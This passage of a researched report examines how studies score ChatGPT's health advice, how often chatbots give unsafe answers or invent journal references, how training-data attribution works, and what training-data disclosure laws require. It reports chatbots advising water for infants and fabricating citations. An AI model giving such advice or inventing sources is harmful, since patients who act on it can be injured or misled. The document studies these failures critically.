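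Some of this apparent rapid improvement would have happened anyway. If answers vary at random, many of the worst ones on the first day were worse than usual by chance, and those will tend to be better the second time. The doctors would have needed to repeat some well-answered questions too, because a few of those answers would probably have got worse.

Repeating every question is better than asking it once, but the way researchers combine the repeats affects the measured accuracy. Garg and Fetzer asked each question three times and kept the majority answer. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the chance that at least two of three tries are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. Someone at home who asks once has a 70% chance of getting a correct answer. For a question that the model usually gets wrong, a majority vote understates its accuracy.

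### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose ChatGPT answers 100 questions about vaccines and supplements, and two experts agree that 60 answers are right, 30 are right but incomplete, and 10 are wrong. The published score will still depend on how the researchers count the incomplete answers.

| How the researchers count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only complete answers pass | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
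| Incomplete answers pass too | (60 + 30) ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Average mark out of 4, with marks of 4, 3 and 1 | (60 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100 = 3.4, and 3.4 ÷ 4 | 85% |

The third method gives a wrong answer a quarter of full marks, as Deiana and colleagues did to get their average of 85.4%. If wrong answers earned nothing and the other marks stayed the same, the average would be 82.5%.

Researchers make the same choice in real studies. In the pituitary study, ChatGPT gave 143 correct answers out of 256 (55.8%) and another 68 that were partly correct but usable. The researchers called both groups "reliable", which makes 82.4%. *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* reports marks for 180 answers on a six-point scale, and there the choice makes an even bigger difference. ChatGPT got full marks for 39.4% of the answers. The figure rises to 57.8% if "nearly all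 correct" also counts, and to 91.7% if anything better than "completely incorrect" counts. The average mark was 4.4 out of 6, or 73%.

The way correct answers are counted can have nearly as large an effect. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a diagnostic tool for medical learners and clinicians* tested GPT-3.5 on 150 medical cases with four possible answers each. The model chose the right answer in 49% of the cases. The paper also gives an accuracy of 74%, which comes from treating the 600 options as separate decisions. When the model picked a wrong option, it still got credit for the other two wrong options it had not picked. A program that got every case wrong would score 50% on this count.

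Marking also depends on how the marker reads the question. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues counted it as an error when models answered "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?" with no, because people should not swallow it. The official answer was yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces, and they thought a human was unlikely to read the question as the models did. But in April 2020 the US president had wondered aloud about injecting disinfectant, and some people who asked the question probably did have their bodies in mind, which made no the safer answer for them.

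### Marking for harm

In an average mark, a missing detail about side effects counts much the same as a missing warning to go to hospital. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) marked for harm directly in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. Between September and December 2024, they put 222 questions in which patients ask for advice on general medicine, women's health and children's health to GPT-4o and three other chatbots, typing in only the question, as a patient might. Fifteen doctors judged whether each answer was as good as one a specialist would write. If it was not, they recorded why, marking it "unsafe" if it could harm someone who acted on it.

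| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe | Average mark out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | not stated | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

GPT-4o scored 3.75 on average, but more than one in eight of its answers were unsafe. Asked about a constipated child, it suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby, without saying that babies under six months should not have water, which can fatally disrupt the salt levels in their blood. Asked how to get playdough out of a child's ear, it recommended gently shaking the child's head. How dangerous both answers are depends on the child's age, which GPT-4o did not ask for. Failing to ask for such details was the most common fault in all four chatbots.

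Some of the judgements were strict. GPT-4o told the parent of a child who had swallowed a penny to stay calm, call the paediatrician and watch for symptoms. The doctor objected that the child might have swallowed something else, such as a button battery, which can kill. A parent who saw the child swallow a penny would probably find GPT-4o's answer reasonable, but one who was only guessing could lose valuable time by following it.

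Draelos and colleagues chose requests for advice because bad answers to them do the most damage, so the 13.5% would be too high for health questions in general. Only one doctor marked each answer, which is a bigger weakness when judging safety than when judging accuracy. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about safety (kappa 0.44 to 0.50) than about other qualities, perhaps because they tolerated different levels of risk.

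A more recent test gave a lower figure. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which covered nerve pain caused by diabetes, found that three of ChatGPT's 60 answers (5%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe, compared with 9.3% for all five chatbots. The models may have improved since 2024, but the questions and markers were also different, so we can't tell from these two figures how much.

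### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask ChatGPT about a supplement often search Google instead, so a search engine is a fair comparison. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put their 150 yes-or-no questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and to seven language models. They collected the top 20 results from each search engine, picked out the relevant passages and used GPT-3 to classify each passage as yes, no or no answer.

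The search results were right 50–70% of the time and the chatbots about 80%, but Fernández-Pichel and colleagues counted pages that gave no clear answer as failures. Among the pages that did answer, 80–90% were right, about the same as the chatbots, so the chatbots' advantage was mostly that they answered the question.

The team simulated two kinds of user to see how this would affect them. A lazy user took the answer from the first page that gave a clear yes or no, usually after looking at one or two results. A diligent user kept reading until they had found answers on three pages, usually after about five results, and chose the majority answer. The diligent user did no better than the lazy one, and both did worse than people who relied on the best chatbots.

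Fernández-Pichel later told Finnegan that 10–15% of the models' responses were inaccurate, but in the paper that range describes the search results, and the chatbots were wrong about 20% of the time. He may have been thinking of the best models. The paper's comparison of chatbots with search engines is also dated, because the team collected only ordinary links, and search engines now often show an AI-written answer above them.

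Search engines also did poorly on the questions that chatbots got wrong. On the 2022 questions that every model got wrong, only 4% of the top ten search results gave the right answer, compared with 60% for all the 2022 questions. One likely reason is that both depend on the same web pages. Checking ChatGPT's answer with a quick search may therefore help least when the answer is most likely to be wrong.

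### What a sound study would fix in advance

The CHART Collaborative (2025) consulted 531 people, including doctors, journal editors and AI researchers, to draw up the 12-item checklist in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. It lists details that researchers should report, including the exact model and version, the dates, the prompts, the number of chat sessions and the standard for a correct answer. Of the 137 earlier studies the group had reviewed, fewer than 40% gave details such as the date or the number of prompts.

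The checklist covers what researchers report, so a team could follow it and still pick the most flattering pass mark after seeing the answers. The pass mark matters most, since it moved the score by 30 points in the invented example. Before they start, researchers should write down what counts as a pass, how they will treat "unsure", and which omissions make an answer unsafe. At least two experts should then mark each answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it.

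They should also fix the questions and their wording, and report leading questions separately from neutral ones. In *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Bilgiç and Karacan (2026) tested GPT-5.3 on haemorrhoids and grouped misleading or risky statements by patients separately. If Tiller's group had added a neutral version of each leading question, readers could have seen how much of the 50% failure rate came from the wording.

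The plan should name the model, the subscription and the language, and say whether ChatGPT may search the web and how many times the team will ask each question. The results should include the average and how often the answers varied.

Studies also need to calculate how many questions to ask. A study needs about 680 questions per chatbot to have a good chance of distinguishing one that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same questions. The studies in Wei's review asked a median of 66.

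Researchers should put the same questions to doctors and mark their answers the same way. Draelos and colleagues believe that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient and can see the records, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the rate.

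## Where an answer comes from when no page is looked up

An accuracy test would not show where ChatGPT learned what it wrote. When ChatGPT searches the web, there is at least a list of the pages it fetched, but no such list exists for answers from memory, because training changes the model's parameters without recording which text changed them.

### One sentence and its many copies

Suppose ChatGPT writes, without looking up a page, that two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective. The CDC publishes this figure, and so do state health departments, hospitals, schools and newspapers, often in different words. Anti-vaccine pages that quote the figure to dispute it add more copies. Developers usually remove exact duplicates before training, but reworded versions tend to survive, so the claim probably appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

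Early in training, the model might give "97" a probability of only 0.01 after the words "two doses of measles vaccine are about". Each text that continues with "97" raises that probability, and the push on the model's score for "97" is proportional to one minus the current probability. A page seen when the probability is 0.01 therefore has about ten times the effect on the score of one seen when it is 0.9. Developers generally shuffle the text, so a school newsletter that happened to come early may have done more to teach the model the figure than the CDC's own page.

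Pages that never mention 97% also affect the answer. Training on a page that says one dose is 93% effective teaches the model to put a percentage in this kind of sentence and to vary it with the number of doses. All of these pages change the same parameters, which the model also uses for sentences that have nothing to do with measles. When someone asks about the vaccine, the model computes probabilities from the trained parameters, and "97" gets the highest one.

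If OpenAI had deleted one copy before training, the probability of "97" might have ended up at 0.8999 instead of 0.9, and ChatGPT would have given the same answer. The same is true of every other copy, including the CDC's. Deleting all the copies would probably change the answer. But by this test no single page is the source, so even someone with full access to the model and its training data may be unable to trace the answer to one page.

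Answers about rare facts can depend more on individual pages. If only two or three pages in the training data give the interval between doses of a little-used vaccine, deleting one of them could change what the model writes.

A person who asks where the 97% comes from may want to know who established it. They will find that on the CDC's website, not by examining ChatGPT.

### Asking ChatGPT for its sources

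When a user replies, "Where did you get that?", the model predicts a likely reply from the conversation so far, which doesn't describe its training. Because "CDC" often appears near the 97% figure, the model will probably name the CDC, which does publish the figure. But it would probably give the same reply if it had learned the figure mainly from newspapers.

Journal references are harder to get right, because each one combines many details that appear together in few places. In April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers for general readers, each with at least three references (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Two researchers looked for all 115 references in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals. They found that 54 (47%) were to papers that did not exist,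 53 (46%) were to real papers but had some wrong details, and 8 (7%) were entirely correct.

The most common mistake was a wrong PMID, the number that identifies a paper in the PubMed database. A model can often guess a journal from the topic, but the surrounding text gives no clue to the PMID. The team marked a reference as inaccurate if a single detail was wrong, so the 7% reflects a strict standard. In about half of the cases, a patient reader could have found a real paper.

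The share of fabricated references ranged from 1 of 10 in immunology and 2 of 9 in infectious disease to 9 of 12 in lung medicine. The fields closest to vaccination had the lowest shares, perhaps because so many pages cite their best-known papers, but the samples are too small to rely on.

ChatGPT stopped using GPT-3.5 long ago, but the problem persisted. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 questions about rosacea, a chronic skin disease, taken from the question-and-answer site Quora. In December 2025 they put each question to the three chatbots without turning on web search. They asked each chatbot for full citations of "the specific external references used" only after it had answered. One of the team then searched for every reference in PubMed and Google Scholar.

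| Chatbot | Questions for which it gave references | References | Fabricated, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 20 of 20 | 152 | 18.2% to 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20 of 20 | 103 | 10.0% to 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 | 43 | 12.5% |

ChatGPT's 18.2% and 50.0% are the lowest and highest rates of fabricated references for individual questions, and the paper gives no overall rate. The range may leave out answers with no fabricated references. Claude's 12.5% seems to describe the one answer in which it made up a reference, since its other five answers with references had no fabricated ones. ChatGPT's overall rate can't be above 50%, but it could be below 18.2% if its range leaves out such answers too.

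The range therefore can't show whether ChatGPT has improved since 2023, when Bhattacharyya's team found that 7 of 11 references on skin diseases did not exist. Uçar and colleagues also did not say whether they had checked that ChatGPT ran no searches. It can start a search on its own, which would probably have reduced the number of fabricated references.

With web search off, the chatbots had not used any references, so Claude's refusal to name any for 14 questions was arguably more accurate than ChatGPT's 152 references. Even a real reference would show only that a relevant paper exists, not how ChatGPT arrived at the answer. This also applies to the partly wrong references that Tiller's group collected. A real reference is still worth using to check the claim.

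It can be as hard for other people to recover an answer as to trace where it came from. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot's advice is recorded only in the company's systems, whereas a doctor's advice is noted in the patient's chart and a drug's side effects can lead to an official report. Users can usually scroll back through their own chats, but a doctor or regulator can't, as the Seattle doctors found when they tried to reconstruct the bromide conversation. DeVerna's team wants patients to have a legal right to these records and companies to report harmful exchanges.

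### Estimating the influence of a training text

Instead of asking the model where an answer came from, researchers who have both the model and its training data can use training-data attribution, a group of methods that estimate which training texts most affected a given output. The most direct method would be to delete one text, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Repeating this for each of billions of texts would take billions of training runs.

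Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- z is a training text, such as a school newsletter about measles, and z′ is the answer whose origin we want to know.
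- θ\* stands for the model's parameters at the end of training.
- L is the penalty from training, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number shows how fast the penalty would change if that parameter changed slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. It shows how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
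- ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

In a model with only two parameters, the measles answer might have the gradient (2, 1), a school newsletter (2, 0) and a news story (0, 2). Without H, the newsletter scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the news story 1 × 2 = 2, so the newsletter seems more influential. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, including H lowers the newsletter's score to 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1, while the news story's stays at 2. High curvature means that the rest of the training data strongly constrain a parameter, so removing one text hardly changes it.

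A positive score means that the text helped. The score divided by the number of training texts estimates how much the penalty on the answer would rise if the model had been trained without that text.

Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a real model, because a model with 8 billion parameters would need a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) cut each gradient of a model that size down to 65,536 numbers so they could score all 365 million texts in its training data.

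The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible penalty, but developers usually stop well before that. It scores one text at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of many texts. For the measles figure, the combined effect of the copies is what we would mainly want to measure.

### What the influential texts contain

Chang and colleagues tested their method, TrackStar, on thousands of simple facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that made the model more likely to give the right answer after brief training on them.

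The texts that most influence a model to state a fact do not necessarily contain that fact. Many only helped the model learn a name or the kind of answer to give. In larger models trained on more text, the influential texts more often contained the fact, so the mismatch may be smaller in the models behind ChatGPT.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, then a second one on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They report that the first model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts it had a fair chance to learn, and the second still knew about 400 of those. Some sentences probably escaped the filter, and the test was multiple choice, so the second model may have found some answers by elimination. Still, a model can apparently get a fact right without having read a sentence that states it.

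The team then looked at the ten most influential sentences for facts that only the first model knew. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably an artefact of the method, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The researchers concluded that influence functions find relevant texts on average, but *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor results across several tasks and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of cases than from accurate calculation. Neither result supports using the top-ranked text as a citation. The top ten texts for the 97% answer might well be pages that mention the measles vaccine but never give the figure.

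### Matching the words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the answer's exact words. *OLMoTrace*, a tool by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. For one of the models, that data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps.

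1. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch must stay within one sentence and must not be part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and picks the stretches with the smallest results.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
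4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how well they match the whole question and answer.

The search is fast because the tool sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, like a dictionary. It can then find a phrase by halving the list roughly 42 times instead of searching through 4.6 trillion tokens. The search took about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

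If OLMo wrote that two doses of measles vaccine are 97% effective, OLMoTrace would probably find those words in far more than ten documents and show ten at random as examples of where they occur. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with some names changed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond fifteen tokens the changed names broke up the matches and the true source no longer ranked first. Similarly, "two doses protect 97 people in 100" would not match a page with the phrase "97% effective".

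### Why outsiders cannot trace ChatGPT's answers

Text matching requires a model's training texts, and influence functions also require its parameters. OpenAI publishes neither for the models behind ChatGPT. A user can paste a sentence from ChatGPT into a search engine, but this only shows where the words appear on the web today, and some of those pages may have copied them from ChatGPT.

OpenAI could run a tool like OLMoTrace itself. Liu and colleagues say that it works for any model if the company running it has the full training data, and their index needed only 40 terabytes of disk space. But they warn that such a tool makes personal information and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find. That gives a company facing copyright lawsuits a reason not to offer one.

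### Which Wikipedia the answers resemble

Outsiders can still look for indirect evidence by checking which source an answer resembles. Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* with Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. They collected pages on subjects such as vaccination, diet and smoking, and picked out facts that appeared both in English and in German, Turkish, Chinese or Italian. They turned these into 2,901 questions and put each one to three models (Llama, Qwen and Aya) in its original language and in English. They then scored how closely each answer agreed with the English passage and with the other-language passage.

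On average, the models' answers agreed more with English Wikipedia in all 24 comparisons (four languages, three models, and questions in either language), by 0.4 to 6.9 points out of 100. This was true even when the question was in Turkish or Chinese, which suggests that the models learned much of their health knowledge from English text.

The scoring favoured English, though. If several English passages matched a question, the team used the highest score, and it translated passages in other languages into English before comparing them, which could have weakened a match. These choices could partly explain a gap of a few points. The length and detail of a Wikipedia page were also only weakly related to the quality of the answers, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.34.

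Even a real gap would not show that the models learned the facts from Wikipedia. Its health pages often cite the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health, whose advice appears widely on the English-language web, so Wikipedia may just resemble the models' other sources.

ChatGPT was not one of the models tested. If it leans towards English sources in the same way, the effect would matter most where advice differs between countries. German doctors give the second measles dose at 15 months, while American doctors usually give it at four to six years. A parent in Germany could get an answer in fluent German that gives the American age. Putting a suitable passage in the prompt makes a large difference. When the researchers gave Llama the relevant extract from Turkish Wikipedia, its agreement with that page rose from 17 to 79.

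### What OpenAI has to disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 (California Legislature, 2024). It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including how they acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

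OpenAI's response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is under 300 words long. It repeats the broad categories in the company's system cards, adds synthetic data (text written by AI) and puts the total at "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a specific dataset. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law as a threat to its trade secrets and free speech. A federal judge refused in March to block it, and xAI argued its appeal on 18 November. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

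Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on an official template. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers have to name large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped website domains by amount of content, but not individual pages or works. The fine for not complying can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

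The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with only a very brief description of its data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries on the template, according to an article on the policy site Tech Policy Press. The Commission could impose penalties from 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which covers the model in the rosacea test, is dated 30 July 2026.

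OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more detail than the Californian document. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it collected as late as August 2026. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Where the template calls for the main domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and community sites, without naming any domain. The Commission's notice gives OpenAI some room to do this, since it calls for both a list of domains and a "summarised narrative form".

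OpenAI also says it generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A claim about measles may therefore have passed from a CDC page into GPT-5.5, into text GPT-5.5 wrote, and then into Astra. This makes it even harder to tell which page the claim came from.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. It had found 39 by 7 August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December it had found 80 and listed 46 models that seemed to lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Small models from the French company Pleias get an A+ for both, so a detailed summary is possible, although Pleias trains on openly licensed text and faces less risk of copyright claims. The EU's AI Office is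 investigating whether developers are complying.

If OpenAI did name its main domains, outsiders could see whether they included the CDC's website or a large forum for supplement users. This would help explain broad patterns, such as why ChatGPT does better on vaccines than on nutrition. Orr argues that even a full list would not show why a company chose its data or how anyone could contest the choice. It would not show where the measles figure came from either. The template also leaves out pages that a system fetches while answering, unless the model learns from them, although the European Commission acknowledges that these pages may strongly influence the output.

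## What the cited links show, and what they do not

A link lets a reader check a ChatGPT answer against an outside source. Suppose ChatGPT writes that two doses of measles vaccine are about 97% effective and links to a CDC web page. A reader could ask four questions about that link, and each needs a different check.

| Check | How to make it | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | Open the link | Anyone |
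| Is it credible? | Look at who publishes the page, when they last revised it and what evidence they give | Anyone with some time and background knowledge |
| Does it support the sentence? | Find the relevant passage and compare it with what ChatGPT wrote | Anyone who can get at the page and understand it |
| Did it shape the answer? | Take the page away, generate the answer again and see whether it changes | OpenAI, and outsiders only for models whose input they control |

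A link can pass some of these checks and fail others. It may lead to a good hospital's page that never mentions the figure, or the page may give the exact figure even though the model would have written "97%" without that page.

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, make similar distinctions and add that a source has to suit the reader's situation. An American page about the second measles dose could fully support ChatGPT's sentence and still mislead a parent in Germany. They also point out that checking takes time, language skills and sometimes access to a paid journal, so links are least helpful to people with the fewest resources. Their paper is conceptual and tests none of this, but the point about effort seems right, because ChatGPT answers in seconds and readers have to check it afterwards, when they already have the answer they wanted.

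### How often ChatGPT shows a source

In November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024, Hagere Yilma of KFF asked ChatGPT, Google's chatbot and Microsoft's whether eleven false claims from a KFF poll were true. Washington and Yilma report in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources* that, in the first two rounds, ChatGPT usually mentioned scientific evidence against a claim without naming a study that readers could check. When Yilma asked whether Covid-19 vaccines had caused thousands of deaths in healthy people, it referred to "clinical trials and real-world data" but gave no details.

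In 2023 ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only in answers about Covid or vaccines. On most other topics it advised people to consult trusted sources without naming any. By 2024 it was naming institutions on a wider range of subjects. This was an improvement, but an answer is still hard to check when it names only an agency with thousands of web pages. Google's chatbot named studies, mostly without links and sometimes with wrong details, while some of the links from Microsoft's chatbot led to other people's summaries of the research.

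Yilma was a single user, and she and Washington warn against generalising from her results. Free users could not get answers from the web until May 2024, so unless she had a paid account, the answers in the first two rounds came from ChatGPT's training, with no web pages to link to.

*Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* followed in August 2025 with a more formal test. Hande Can Güvercin and two colleagues at Ankara University asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, 20 common questions without logging in. Nine experts scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The answers averaged 8.9 for scientific accuracy and 9.4 for being easy to understand, but 4.5 for source attribution, which the scoring form defined as referring to reliable sources or organisations.

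The experts' marks for sources averaged 4.5 but varied widely, and about a fifth were a 9 or a 10. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was −0.005 for sources, compared with 0.586 for accuracy, so the experts agreed on the sourcing marks no better than chance. Another measure, the intraclass correlation, was 0.582 for sources, the highest of the six qualities. The two results are compatible if the experts roughly agreed on which answers had better sources but not on how many points they deserved. For example, one expert might give 8 to an answer that mentions the WHO, while another, who expected a link, gives it 2. The scoring form had no rule for such cases, and the team held no practice session.

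It is also unclear what kind of answers received the 4.5. The team did not ask ChatGPT for sources, and did not report whether ChatGPT had searched the web, which the free version could do by then. The experts read the answers on paper, so they could not have opened any links. The low mark is good evidence that ChatGPT's answers did not look well sourced to doctors, but little evidence of how good any sources were.

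The marks for sources varied considerably between questions, averaging 6.4 for the answers on aluminium in vaccines and on whether drug companies knowingly endanger children, but only 2.9 for the answer on live vaccines in pregnancy. This is unfortunate because a pregnant woman has more reason to check her answer than someone who is curious about aluminium.

In *Trust, truth and transparency*, ChatGPT-5 gave no references in its answers about surgery until the researchers asked for them, while ChatGPT-5 Think, a version that reasons for longer, gave them unprompted. All nine chatbots tested gave references when asked. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of earlier studies, also found that chatbots often gave no references unless asked.

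The newest test suggests that ChatGPT still usually answers without linking to sources. On 3 August 2026, Ying and colleagues typed eleven popular Google searches about a wrist injury, such as "tfcc surgery", into four chatbots, all of which had web search available by default. ChatGPT 5.5 gave source links in one of its eleven answers, Microsoft's Copilot in five and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave links in all eleven. With so few questions, ChatGPT's true rate could be as high as about 40%. It may also search more often when a question obviously depends on recent news.

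In the same test, two orthopaedic doctors found no inaccurate or misleading statements in the answers from ChatGPT or Perplexity, but found some in four of Copilot's eleven answers and four of Gemini's. ChatGPT gave links in one answer and Copilot in five, so the number of links was a poor guide to accuracy.

Turning on search does not guarantee links either. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave users in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots. Of the 5,272 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models, 25% contained no citation. According to the logs, the models had fetched no page for 24% of the answers. LMArena reached these models through OpenAI's programming interface, so ChatGPT itself may have behaved somewhat differently.

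### Whether the page exists, and who publishes it

The pages ChatGPT links to almost always exist. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, collected 618 links from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and discarded only three, because the page was missing or refused access. This is a great improvement on models writing from memory, which have invented references.

References to journal papers remain less dependable than links. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49.34% of the references ChatGPT-5 gave on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record exactly. Typing errors counted as mismatches, so more than half probably led to a real paper. One medical student graded each set, and nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations.

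Jacques and colleagues mainly wanted to know who publishes the cited pages. On 11 January 2026 they entered 100 questions from a Google collection of common health searches, each in a new chat. After each question they typed, "Please include sources with links in your response." They classified the pages with an automated process.

| Type of source | Share of 615 sources |
|---|---|
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 30.6% |
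| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 12.4% |
| Websites of private practices | 11.9% |
| Wikipedia | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News media | 0.8% |

Jacques and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the sources were established institutions. That total includes Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and the share is 65% without it. Wikipedia was the most cited source, just ahead of two large American hospital groups, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic, with nearly 10% each.

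The commercial group includes the health publishers Healthline and WebMD, as well as the websites of Tylenol, Benadryl and Listerine. A manufacturer may describe its own product accurately, but a reader who sees only a small link might not notice that the advice on allergy tablets comes from a company that sells them.

Many of the pages lacked details that help readers judge a source. About 61% listed no references, 65% did not name an author, and 41% were either dated before 2020 or had no date. Because the researchers counted old and undated pages together, it is impossible to tell how many were old.

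These features are also imperfect signs of quality. All the Wikipedia pages listed references, but only 13% of the pages from medical institutions did. A notice that a doctor had reviewed the page appeared on 71% of commercial pages and 13% of government ones. Wikipedia and WebMD would look better than the US National Institutes of Health if judged only by references and review notices. Hospitals and agencies rely on their reputation instead, which works only for readers who recognise and trust the name. An agency can also rewrite its own pages, as the CDC has done on vaccines.

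These results probably make ChatGPT look better than it is. The Pro model is available only on expensive plans, and the researchers asked for sources, which prompted ChatGPT to find them. Common searches about symptoms also lead readily to hospital websites, but questions about greens powders might not.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four chatbots on harder material in the second half of 2025, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 of them about health. They put each claim to the chatbots in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who believed it. They used the chatbots' ordinary websites with web search switched on, and judged each linked site mainly by its rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets and other sites. They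 also measured how many of the chatbots' factual statements the linked pages supported.

| Chatbot (health claims only) | Links to credible sites | Links to low-credibility sites | Statements that the linked pages support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 82.4% | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.9% | 86.3% |
| Perplexity | 91.8% | 0.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen Chat (Alibaba) | 90.3% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

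Links that were neither credible nor low in credibility went to sites with a mixed record, such as social media. The percentages leave out sites with no rating, and a small supplement shop is unlikely to have one.

Only a small share of GPT-5's links went to disinformation sites, but it gave an average of 20 links per conversation, and about 15% of its conversations across all five topics had at least one such link. In about a tenth of conversations, GPT-5 switched to its slower reasoning mode, and 95% of its health links in that mode were to credible sites, compared with 75% otherwise. The model chose when to switch, so part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. If the gap held, it would be good news, because longer reasoning has since become common.

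GPT-4o gave slightly more low-credibility links to users who believed the claim than to users who wanted to check it (2.7% against 1.8% across all topics). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Whether the page supports the sentence

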